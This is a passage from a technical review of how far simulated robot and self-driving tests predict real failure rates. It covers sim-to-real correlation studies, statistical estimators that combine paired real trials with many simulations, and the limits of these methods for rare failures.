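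The penalty is only a proxy for the real discrepancy. If every version of the simulator leaves out the same effect, the versions' predictions can agree and all be wrong. In a simulated race-car test, where the test simulator included effects that the training simulator lacked, the method was still the only one of four to meet the limit. The added caution probably helped even though the predictions could not show the missing effects, but it is not guaranteed to be enough in other cases.

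### Fitting the ranges to real data

Recordings of the real system can replace some of the guesswork in choosing simulator settings. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that chooses the distribution of settings under which the recorded motions are most likely, then trains the policy on settings drawn from it. They prove that with enough data, the fitted distribution concentrates on the true settings.

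This would make the average much more informative. Once more than half of the simulated runs use settings that behave almost like reality, the real failure rate is at most about twice the average. But Fickinger and colleagues' proof assumes that one of the simulator's settings matches reality exactly, and it doesn't establish how much data is enough.

The recordings must also distinguish the true settings from the others. A car that only brakes gently slows down almost identically on dry and wet roads, so recordings of it provide little information about how much grip is left for an emergency stop. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in such cases the fitted distribution approaches a set of settings that can't be distinguished using the data, some of which may be much more dangerous than others. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, notes that many different settings can produce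 the same motion. For example, a heavy robot with strong motors can accelerate exactly like a light one with weak motors, but the two accelerate differently when carrying the same load.

If no setting matches reality, the method still converges to the settings that fit the recordings best. If the recordings contain only ordinary operation, those settings may poorly represent what happens just before a failure. The fitted range may also be narrow, which could make the estimate look more precise than it is.

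*Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025) infers a distribution of simulator settings from a single real run of a robot handling a flexible object, then trains a specialist policy for that object. Such a policy can perform very well in the conditions it was fitted to, but its simulated failure rate wouldn't apply to a different object. The robot can also change. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that repairs often altered some aspects of their robot hand, so engineers who rely on a fitted distribution would need new recordings after each repair.

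## Do simulated success rates of robots match real ones?

The most direct way to check a simulator's scores is to run the same policies in the simulator and on real robots, as Kadian and colleagues did for navigation. Since 2024, several teams have done this with robot arms that handle everyday objects. The simulated results often roughly matched the real ranking of the policies, but the simulated failure rate for an individual policy can be too high or too low by 10 to 30 percentage points or more.

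### SIMPLER

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common laboratory set-ups. Its purpose was to compare policies, not to reproduce real behaviour one-to-one. The policies were trained on real data, so they could not learn to exploit the simulator's errors during training.

The study covers RT-1 at three stages of training, RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo, all policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. On the Google Robot, one of the two set-ups, a full test of a policy took 75 real trials at picking up a Coke can, 60 at moving one object near another and 54 at opening and closing drawers. The team stopped the drawer test of the least-trained RT-1 after two trials because the policy could have damaged the robot. Including the remaining tasks, there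 were about 1,500 real trials in total.

Li and colleagues tried two ways to deal with the simulator's unrealistic images. In one, they randomized the lighting, backgrounds and table textures and averaged the results. In the other, called visual matching, they put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated robot and copied real colours onto the robot and objects.

They point out two weaknesses in the Pearson correlation, which Kadian and colleagues used as their sim-vs-real correlation. It measures only how well the scores fit a straight line, and if the policies perform similarly, small differences in real scores can change it drastically. The Spearman correlation avoids the first weakness by applying the same formula to the policies' ranks. It is 1 if the simulator ranks the policies in their real order and −1 if it reverses that order. But swapping two nearly equal policies can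 lower it as much as swapping a good one and a bad one.

Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$ and there are $N$ policies, then

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\ |R_i-R_j|\cdot v_{ij},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator and reality disagree about the order of policies $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, this finds the largest real difference that the simulator got the wrong way round, then averages over the policies. A value of 0 means that the order is right.

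The table shows results for the Coke can task with randomized images.

| Policy | Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of the way through training | 8% | 19% |
| RT-2-X | 9% | 18% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 15% | 10% |
| RT-1-X | 24% | 51% |
| Octo-Base | 71% | 99% |

A sixth policy, RT-1 from the start of training, failed in 87% of real trials. Over all six policies, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.96. But the simulated failure rates were roughly double the real ones for three policies, and almost a third lower than the real one for the fully trained RT-1.

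The correlation is high mainly because some policies are much better than others. Among the three best, the simulated order is the reverse of the real one, though their real scores differ by at most five trials out of 75, which could be chance. The simulation also reversed the order of the two worst policies, whose real failure rates differ by 16 percentage points. These two errors account for most of the MMRV of 0.084.

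Visual matching gave an average Pearson correlation of 0.92 over three tasks, compared with 0.78 for randomized images. On the drawer tasks alone, it raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.94. But in a test with three policies on those tasks, even the best combination of matched images left an average gap of 14 points between real and simulated success.

Other changes to the simulator also affected the success rates much more than they affected the correlation. Different friction and mass values changed success rates by up to 15%, while the correlation stayed high. With visual matching, Octo-Base never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29% of runs with one of the retouched versions.

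*AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system for testing real robots with very little human help, includes a later check of the SIMPLER simulator. Two of the paper's authors had also worked on SIMPLER. The simulator was accurate for some policies and tasks but not others. For example, the Open-π0 policy did very poorly in simulation at putting an eggplant in a sink but had a high success rate on the real robot.

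### What a correlation supports

Suppose three policies fail in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs and in 10%, 20% and 30% of real ones. The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1 and the MMRV is 0, although every real failure rate is ten times the simulated one. All three measures would have the same values if the real rates were 51%, 52% and 53%.

This happens because the Pearson correlation is 1 whenever

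$$\text{real rate}=a+b\times\text{simulated rate}$$

for any $a$ and any positive $b$. A high correlation means that some line of this kind fits, but real trials are needed to find $a$ and $b$. SureSim, a method that combines a few real trials with many simulated ones, uses real trials to correct the simulated average.

A correlation can also be high when the simulator ranks the policies wrongly. Researchers often pool tasks because they have too few policies to calculate a stable correlation for each one. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, pools 16 pairs of method and task because each task has only four methods. For example, on an easy task, policy A might succeed in 90% of simulated runs and 80% of real ones, while policy B succeeds in 80% of simulated runs and 90% of real ones. On a hard task, A might succeed in 20% of simulated runs and 10%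 of real ones, while B succeeds in 10% of simulated runs and 20% of real ones. The Pearson correlation over these four points is 0.96 because the simulator correctly predicts which task is harder, but it picks the wrong policy on both tasks.

### Three comparisons from 2026

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay et al., 2026) reports almost the same figure for picking up objects, a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates. Its simulated benchmark has thousands of indoor scenes, and the policies tested include three π policies from the company Physical Intelligence. The real scores come from 752 picking trials in RoboArena, where several laboratories test policies on real robots. The Spearman correlation was 0.98, which is only possible with at least eight policies, unless some tie. With eight, a 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation would run from about 0.8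 to 0.99. The correlations for opening and closing furniture were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

The simulated and real trials are not paired, because the RoboArena robots picked up different objects in different rooms. The success criteria also differ. A simulated run succeeds if the robot lifts the object by at least 1 cm, while the real scores use RoboArena's criteria for partial success. So even a perfect simulator could give success rates that differ from the real ones.

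Simulated results also depend on how the instruction is worded. With phrases common in the training data, the older policy π0 came within 1 point of the newer π0.5, but with other phrases it was 14 points behind. Anyone using the benchmark to choose between the two would have to know how people will phrase their requests.

*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated rooms from panoramic photographs and reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates. The study tested four kinds of policy (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0) on three tasks, each at four levels of difficulty: familiar conditions, a new scene, a new object, or both. Each combination had 100 simulated runs and 20 real ones, for 960 real trials in total. Real success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, and simulated ones from 13% to 91%.

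| Task | Average simulated failure rate | Average real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Setting tableware | 44% | 42% |
| Opening a microwave | 42% | 29% |
| Folding cloth | 53% | 73% |
| All three | 46% | 48% |

The overall averages nearly agree because the simulator's underestimates of success with microwaves offset its overestimates with cloth. Across the 48 combinations, simulated and real rates differed by 17 points on average. With this many trials, chance would explain only about 8 of those points. π0, for example, failed to set unfamiliar tableware in 47% of simulated runs and 10% of real ones.

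Averaging over tasks also raises the correlation. The 0.91 comes from 16 points, each an average over the three tasks. Without averaging, the correlation across all 48 combinations is about 0.80.

The two scores in each pair also come from different trained policies. The policies tested in simulation had learned from 100 simulated demonstrations per task, and those tested on the real robot had learned from 50 real ones. Averaged over all conditions, the four kinds of policy ranked in the same order in both. This is evidence that the simulator can show which learning method works better, but weaker evidence that a particular trained policy's simulated score predicts its real one.

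*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with the same real robot. The study tested five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take images and instructions as input, on nine tabletop tasks. Three of the policies were from the π family and two were versions of GR00T. The study varied the lighting and image quality, object layout, instruction wording, and the objects themselves, and included 1,115 real runs and 11,800 simulated ones.

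| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after further training of the policies | 0.875 | 0.015 |

SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation was also 0.40 in this study, compared with 0.92 in the original one. The newer study used different policies and tasks and more varied conditions, so a correlation measured on one set of policies and tasks may not hold for another. The Spearman figures are also uncertain because they cover only five policies. A random order of five policies has a correlation of 0.7 or more with the real order 12% of the time. Each policy had five real runs per task and type of variation, so each real ranking depends on 45 runs per policy. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error of a policy's measured success rate is about 7 percentage points.

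When SIMPLER varied the instructions, its MMRV was 0.226, so the simulation ranked at least two policies in the wrong order even though their real success rates differed by at least 22.6 points. This is a much worse mistake than misordering the three best policies on the Coke can task.

The study also compares which changes hurt the policies most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by a new layout. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena a new layout was by far the most harmful. A developer relying on VLA-Arena might therefore collect training data for the wrong weakness. SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects.

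The last row of the table shows results after training each policy briefly on demonstrations recorded in the simulator. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with reality. With 20, the simulator reproduced the policies' real weaknesses less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies became too specialized in the simulated scenes. Because the study chose ten by comparing the results with the real scores, the correlation of 0.875 is probably somewhat too high, like Kadian and colleagues' best correlation. The extra training also lowered the π policies' simulated success at stacking cubes, although the overall correlation rose. Replacing a banana with a carrot, a hotdog or other objects in REALM changed the success rates but not how the policies ranked.

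### Simulators that are learned video models

A conventional simulator calculates forces and contacts, then draws the scene. A learned video model predicts the next camera image directly from earlier images and the robot's actions, so nobody has to model every object by hand. The video model can also handle cloth, rope and piles of small objects, which are hard to simulate with equations.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, train one such model per task on about 600 recordings of a person moving the robot around, which takes about six hours to collect. The model works in three steps:

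1. An encoder compresses each camera image into a small grid of numbers.
2. A second network takes the last few grids and the robot's actions, starts from random noise in place of the next grid, and removes the noise until it has a prediction.
3. A decoder turns the predicted grid back into an image.

To test a policy, the researchers give the model a first image from the real robot. The policy chooses an action based on that image, the model predicts the next image, and the cycle repeats. Because the model builds on its own predictions, errors can add up as in the accumulation bound. Wang and colleagues add a little noise to the earlier images during training so that the model learns to handle imperfect input. The model can run for more than ten minutes at 15 images per second on one consumer graphics card.

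One study tested ACT, Diffusion Policy, π0 and π0.5 at several stages of training. The four tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile. Each version of each policy had 20 real and 20 simulated runs per task, from the same starting positions. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, but on three of them the policies tended to score slightly higher in the learned simulator than on the robot. Most of the scores are partial credit, such as how many clips the rope went through, so they don't translate directly into failure rates. The starting positions also came from the distribution the simulator was trained on, which makes them easier to simulate.

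Google DeepMind's test used a much larger video model, Veo 2, which generates video from text. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) trained it further on robot recordings. The model receives the first images from four cameras and the positions the policy commands for the robot's two arms, and predicts what all four cameras will see. People watched the 8-second videos and judged whether each run had succeeded.

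One study compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction in simulation and on the real robot. Including further tests in altered scenes, it ran more than 1,600 real trials. The simulation model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their real success rates, whereas Wang and colleagues' model overestimated them.

To alter the scenes, the team used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to the first image, then recreated the scene with real objects. The model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce the best policy's success most and a soft toy least. The correlation across the kinds of change was 0.86. But all the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made it harder to tell the policies apart.

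The model still makes mistakes that a physics simulator would not. In one video, a new object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is touching something else. An error like this could make a failed run look like a success, or the reverse. Small objects and close contact remain difficult for the model. The 8-second runs are also too short to show failures that develop slowly.

The model also helped find specific dangers. When told to quickly grab a red block, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This supports the claim that such failures can happen, but not an estimate of how often they do.

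### From tens of percent to one in a million

All these comparisons involve policies that fail often, usually in at least 5% of runs and sometimes in nearly all. Such frequent failures make it feasible to check whether a simulator ranks two policies correctly. If one policy fails in 10% of real runs and the other in 20%, about 155 runs of each give an 80% chance of confirming which is better at 95% confidence. If the failure rates are one and two in a million, the same test takes about 18 million runs of each.

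Extrapolating from frequent failures to rare ones doesn't work either. A straight line fitted to Lu and colleagues' 16 averages predicts a real failure rate of −4% for a policy that never fails in simulation. The 95% confidence interval reaches 11%, or 110,000 failures per million runs. More real trials would narrow the interval, but an error of only 0.1 percentage points in the predicted rate would still be 1,000 failures per million runs.

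Rare failures are also likely to have different causes from common ones. A robot that misses a can one time in five often does so because it misjudges where the can is or how to grip it, and even a simulator with approximate physics produces many such mistakes. Once developers have fixed the common problems, a larger share of the remaining failures comes from unusual events, such as the lorry with reflective film. A correlation based on missed cans is not evidence that the simulator can produce these events. A video model has a similar limitation, because it learns from recordings that are unlikely to include such events.

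Simulation may not even rank policies in the same order as real tests. SIMPLER separated good policies from very bad ones, but not the three best from each other. A company deciding whether to release new driving software usually compares it with the version already on the road, and those two may differ by much less than a fully trained RT-1 differs from one at the start of its training.

The method could still be useful for cars if developers applied it to events common enough to count, such as hard braking. They could run several software versions in simulation and on the road, and check whether the simulator ranks them correctly by how often they brake hard. To draw conclusions about fatal crashes, they would also have to show that versions that brake hard less often have fewer fatal crashes, which is uncertain for the same reason that extrapolating from near misses is.

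## Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

A simulator that ranks policies correctly still doesn't give their real failure rates. Several recent methods estimate the real rate by averaging many simulated trials, then correcting that average by the difference between simulated and real results in a few paired trials.

### The simulated average plus a measured correction

Let $F_i$ be the real outcome of paired trial $i$, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let $G_i$ be the simulated outcome of the same situation. Developers run $n$ paired trials and simulate another $k$ situations without a real trial, with outcomes $G'_j$. The estimate of the real rate is

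$$\hat r=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}G'_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-G_i).$$

Suppose a robot fails in 18% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it fails 12 times in reality and 8 times in simulation, so the simulation understates the failure rate by 8 percentage points. Adding this difference to 18% gives an estimated real failure rate of 26%. The real trials alone would have given 24%, but the simulated robot failed in 16% of the paired situations and 18% of the others, which suggests that the paired situations happened to be slightly easier.

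If all the situations come from the same distribution, $G$ and $G'$ have the same expected value, whatever it is. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

$$\mathbb E[G']+\mathbb E[F]-\mathbb E[G]=\mathbb E[F],$$

which is the real rate. The simulator's errors cancel however large they are, and even a simulator that tossed a coin to decide each outcome would give the right answer on average.

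The coin tosses would make the estimate noisier, though. If the paired and unpaired situations are independent, the estimate's variance is $\mathrm{Var}(F-G)/n+\mathrm{Var}(G)/k$. More simulation shrinks the second term, but only more paired trials or a better simulator can shrink the first. An upper confidence bound on the correction is a discrepancy term that comes from data, and its size depends on the number of real trials.

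### How much a good simulator saves

Developers can give a poor simulator less weight. *Sim2Val* multiplies the simulated outcomes by a coefficient $\beta$, which makes them a control variate, a statistician's term for a quantity that is correlated with the target and has an average that is easier to measure:

$$\hat r_\beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j.$$

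At $\beta=0$ this is the average of the real trials, and at $\beta=1$ it is the estimate above. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}n-\frac{2\beta}{n}\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\Big(\frac1n+\frac1k\Big).$$

This is a quadratic in $\beta$ with its minimum at $\beta=\frac{k}{k+n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)/\mathrm{Var}(G)$, where the variance becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\Big(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\Big).$$

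Real trials alone have a variance of $\mathrm{Var}(F)/n$, so the factor in brackets is the fraction of that variance that remains after adding simulated trials. The correlation $\rho$ is between the real and simulated outcomes of one policy across situations. With unlimited simulation, the factor is 0.75 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.19 at 0.9. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the same squared correlation to plan how many real measurements a study needs.

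The largest saving in real trials in *Sim2Val* comes from a neural simulator that rebuilds recorded drives. The team had 138 real recordings of a car at intersections, each paired with a simulation of the same driving policy, and 781 unpaired simulations. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle, and the correlation between the real and simulated distances was 0.995. The real recordings alone gave 10.6 metres with a standard error of 1.0 metres, and the combined estimate was 9.6 metres with a standard error of 0.4 metres. The variance fell by 82.9%, so reaching the same precision with real recordings alone would have taken 807 of them. With a perfect simulator, the combined estimate would have been as precise as one from 919 real recordings (138 + 781).

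But an average distance of 10 metres is not a failure rate, and how close a car comes to others at an intersection probably depends mostly on the traffic, which the simulator copied from the recordings. The correlation was much lower, about 0.43, for a measure more closely related to safety, the share of intersection runs in which the time to collision fell below one second. In that test, a simulation with reactive traffic stood in for reality, and the simulator was a simpler one in which the other cars followed fixed paths. With the test's 565 paired and 1,320 unpaired runs, the formula gives a 13% reduction in variance.

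In *Sim2Val*'s tests of a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was only 0.07. Combining 200 paired trials with 400 unpaired simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. A model trained on 50 of the paired trials to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance was still only about 6% below that of the 200 real trials alone. *Sim2Val* reports that matching this without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. That figure seems to leave out the 50 trials used for training. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so 13 more than the original 200 would have been enough.

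These correlations are separate from the correlation between simulated and real results across policies. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) trained 45 policies for each of two simulated robots. A physics simulator stood in for reality, and a learned model served as the simulation. The learned model ranked about 98% of policy pairs correctly on one task and 90% on the other. They also started both policies in a pair from the same initial conditions, since the model might misjudge both in the same way and the errors would cancel. The correlations between the errors were only 0.007 and 0.09. Matching the starts changed the standard deviation of the comparison by about 2%, because the policies soon took different paths.

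### SureSim

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Their method, SureSim, is a form of prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed for studies where a machine-learning model can predict thousands of outcomes but people can check only a few. In SureSim, the simulator supplies the predictions, and the coefficient $\beta$ is 1.

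The team collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They tested a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and the π0 policy after further training on seven objects. They scored each trial from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. For each real trial, they averaged many simulated runs from slightly different starting positions to reduce the effect of chance. Every test used 60 paired evaluations.

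| Policy and starting positions | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real-minus-simulated differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, or by 14.4%. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the same width could be reached with about a quarter fewer real trials. The variance of the differences between real and simulated scores was about half that of the real scores, which suggests a larger reduction was possible. SureSim probably falls short of it because its intervals are made wider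 to be valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores.

In the last row, the policy almost always succeeded, so there was little variation for the simulator to predict. The differences varied twice as much as the real scores, and no version of SureSim did better than real trials alone. A policy ready for deployment should resemble this one more than the tomato policy.

In the second test, the intervals stopped narrowing after about 500 additional simulations, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. Mahboob and colleagues criticize this family of methods because adding many simulations doesn't bring proportional gains. In their alternative, simulators predict whether the next real result will be above or below the running average, and the estimate gives more weight to real results on which the prediction was more confident. This can be more accurate than a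 plain average, but the unequal weights can introduce a bias. Mahboob and colleagues prove that the method helps only if it reduces variance by more than the square of that bias.

### Intervals that are too narrow

*Sim2Val* estimates the variance from the paired trials and uses it in Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can be far from its average. Badithela and colleagues object that the inequality requires the true variance or an upper bound on it, and that an estimate from a few trials can be too low.

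The comparison used artificial data with a known average and 100 paired trials. At the lower confidence levels, *Sim2Val*'s intervals missed the true average more often than they should have, and adding simulated data made this worse. At 99% confidence they were valid and still narrower than SureSim's. But a developer with one real data set doesn't know the true average, so they can't tell whether *Sim2Val*'s intervals are valid. SureSim's intervals met their stated confidence level in every test.

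*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for prediction-powered inference with an adjustable coefficient, $\beta$. If developers use the same trials to choose $\beta$ and to calculate the estimate, the result is slightly biased and its estimated variance tends to be too low, because they chose $\beta$ to make that variance small. One remedy is to split the trials in half and choose $\beta$ for each half using the other half. *Sim2Val* calls the bias very small and suggests using separate data to remove it.

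Even when developers choose the coefficient correctly, having to choose it can make the adjusted estimate worse than one from real trials alone. For data that follow a bell curve, Mani and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited simulation, the adjusted estimate is better only if the correlation is above $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is 0.13 for 60 paired trials. For the 200 trials with the four-legged robot it is 0.071, and the team measured a correlation of 0.073, so the simulator barely improved the estimate.

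Chebyshev's inequality also gives very wide intervals at the high confidence levels that safety claims may need. At 95% confidence, the interval extends 4.5 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with about 2 for a bell curve. At 99.99%, it extends 100 standard errors, compared with 3.9. SureSim's intervals widen much more slowly as the confidence level rises, but they require a score with known limits, such as 0 and 1.

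### What happens when failures are rare

Suppose a policy fails once in 10,000 runs in both simulation and reality, and half of the real failures happen in situations where the simulated run also fails. If $q$ is the failure rate and $c$ the share of failures that coincide, the covariance of the two outcomes is $cq-q^2$ and the variance of each is $q(1-q)$. The correlation is therefore

$$\rho=\frac{c-q}{1-q}\approx c.$$

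With $c=0.5$, the correlation is about 0.5, so the variance falls by at most 25%, no matter how many simulations the developer adds. At best, 10,000 paired trials are as informative as 13,333 real ones. The 10,000 paired trials contain one real failure on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none.

The table shows how many paired trials it takes to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10%, assuming unlimited simulation.

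| Share of failures that coincide | Paired trials needed | Real failures expected among them |
|---|---|---|
| None (real trials alone do as well) | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 50% | 750,000 | 75 |
| 90% | 190,000 | 19 |
| 99% | 20,000 | 2 |

The result in the last row holds only if the developer already knows that the correlation is 0.99, and the developer can't establish that from two real failures. Even if the simulator reproduced both, the share of all real failures it reproduces could still be as low as 22%, at 95% confidence.

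The correlation can't be high if the simulator misses many real failures. Even if every simulated failure also happens in reality, the squared correlation is about equal to the simulated failure rate divided by the real one. In the invented example, with 28 simulated and 104 real failures per million runs, this limits the reduction in variance to 27%.

Chance also limits how much simulation can reduce the variance. Even if the simulator could calculate the exact real probability of failure in each of the three kinds of situation in that example, the variance would fall by less than 0.2%. The policy fails in only 0.3% of real runs even when there is a pedestrian, so knowing the probability gives little information about which runs will fail. To do better, a simulator would have to reproduce the details that decide each run, and the track tests by Fremont and colleagues showed how much those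 can vary between repeats of the same case.

Rare failures can also make an interval look far more precise than it is. In the example with a rate of one in 10,000, there is a 22% chance that 10,000 paired trials contain no failures in either reality or simulation. All the differences are then zero, and so is their estimated variance. A standard interval calculated from them narrows around the simulated rate, even if reality includes failures that the simulator cannot produce.

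A bound that avoids this mistake is no tighter than one from the real trials alone. Every real failure either also occurs in simulation or is a case of false confidence, so the real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of false confidence. If 10,000 paired trials show no false confidence, the rule of three puts its rate below 3 in 10,000. Adding the simulated rate of 1 in 10,000 gives an upper bound of 4 in 10,000. If none of the real trials failed, those trials alone would give a bound of 3 in 10,000.

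### What the paired trials must look like

Even for common failures, the simulator's errors cancel only if the situations in both the paired trials and the additional simulations are random draws from the deployment distribution. Each additional simulation therefore needs a situation that represents deployment, usually from a recording. *Sim2Val* notes that test teams often collect more of the interesting or dangerous situations. Developers can correct for this with importance weights, but only if they know how much more often they drew each kind than it occurs in deployment.

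This condition was hard to meet in SureSim's experiments. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so they ran the additional simulations on objects from a different repository, leaving out kinds that had no counterpart among the real ones. In the second test, the simulated scores averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones. The formula therefore gives an estimate of about 0.78, although the real scores averaged 0.825. If the repository's objects are harder, the estimate is too low, and the correction can't reveal the error.

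Developers must also reconstruct every situation in the same way. The reconstructions don't have to be accurate for the estimate to be unbiased, but they have to be equally inaccurate in the paired scenes and the simulation-only ones. If engineers adjusted each paired scene by hand until it matched the real result and generated the rest automatically, the difference measured on the paired scenes would be too small for the automatic ones. Using the same automatic method for every scene avoids this. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same estimator for robots that handle objects, reconstructs its scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that builds a 3D scene from photographs. Developers should also keep the real trials that are hard to reconstruct. If the team leaves out the lorry with reflective film because nobody can simulate it, the estimate leaves out that failure too.

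The correction, like any result from real trials, applies only to the version of the policy that developers tested. This is a serious limitation for companies that update their software every few weeks.

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) uses older data to reduce the number of real trials needed after a policy is updated. It trains a neural network to predict the real result from the features of a situation, using data from earlier versions of the policy, other regions or simulations of a different policy. It then treats the network's prediction as the simulated outcome and corrects it with real trials of the current policy, so it doesn't need a matching simulation of each real trial. One test used 1,000 results for each of five earlier driving policies and 200 for the current one. The older data cut the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, making it about as precise as an estimate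 from 325 results for the current policy alone. In another test, results from the United States cut the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15–20%.

The old data is useful only for improving the predictions. The correction still needs results for the current policy in situations drawn from its deployment distribution, or the estimate is no longer unbiased. The two driving tests also measured average performance, and the first used a detailed simulation in place of the real world. Luo and colleagues leave rare, severe outcomes to future work, as *Sim2Val* does.

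### Choosing which real trials to run

So far the real trials have been a random sample. Developers could learn more from the same number of trials by choosing more situations where the simulator is likely to be wrong, which Badithela and colleagues suggest as a next step. If they weight the results to correct for the uneven selection, as in importance sampling, the estimate stays unbiased as long as every situation has some chance of being chosen.

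In the invented example, estimating the real rate of 104 per million with a standard error of 10% takes about 960,000 randomly drawn real trials. The developer can reduce that number by dividing the trials among the three kinds of situation in proportion to each one's share of real runs times the square root of its failure rate, which gives the lowest variance for rare failures. The real failure rates are unknown, so the developer uses the simulated ones.

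| Situation | Share of real runs | Share of chosen trials |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car in lane | 80% | 51% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 18% | 36% |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 2% | 13% |

This takes about 370,000 trials, a reduction of more than 60%, even though the simulator's failure rates are too low by a factor of two for left turns and three for pedestrians. Knowing the real rates would reduce the number only slightly further, to about 350,000. In this example, the simulator is much more useful for deciding which real trials to run than for predicting their results. The estimate can still include failures that the simulator does not produce. If reflective film on a lorry causes a crash while the car is following it in lane, the trials would include fewer such crashes than a random sample of the same size, but each would count as about 1.6 crashes. However,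 370,000 trials are far more than anyone could stage on a track.

Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, go further and update the choice after every result. Their method predicts all unobserved outcomes, usually picks one where the prediction is uncertain, observes the true outcome and then improves the predictions. They prove that the estimate is unbiased for any number of observations. The confidence intervals are only guaranteed to be accurate as the number of observations grows, and the team had to enlarge its first variance estimate because it was sometimes too small. On eight general data sets, the method usually needed fewer observations than an earlier one that decides on each item in a fixed order, but simpler methods, including random selection, sometimes did better.

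*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) chooses which camera angles, table heights and object positions to test on real robots, with a budget of 100 trials. That is far too few to measure rare failures.

Developers who only want to find failures can drop the weights. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* uses a control variate to correct the simulator's predictions in each small region of the space of situations, then tests the situations where failure is most likely, avoiding those too similar to earlier tests. The method found up to twice as many failures as random testing and other active methods in tests that included driving and a real four-legged robot. The share of these trials that fail isn't an estimate of the real failure rate, because the method chose situations where failure was likely.

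## The case made that a simulator can be trusted

Paired trials can measure a simulator's error only for failures common enough to occur in them. For rarer failures, developers have to argue that the simulator is also accurate in situations they have not tested in reality. They usually do this in a credibility assessment, a documented case that a simulator is accurate enough for one stated use.

### Verification and validation

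Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether those equations match the real world. A simulator can pass either check and fail the other.

A car that brakes from 20 m/s at a constant 8 m/s² should stop in 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres, according to the equations of motion. A simple program that moves the car every 0.1 seconds, using its speed at the start of each step, gives 26 metres. Steps of 0.05 seconds give 25.5 metres, and steps of 0.025 seconds give 25.25 metres. Engineers can check without a real car that the error halves each time the step does, as it should for a correct program of this kind.

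Validation requires measurements from the real car. If the simulator's equations give a stopping distance of 25 metres and the real car takes 30, the simulator is wrong by 5 metres however accurately the program solves those equations. Shorter time steps only bring its answer closer to 25.

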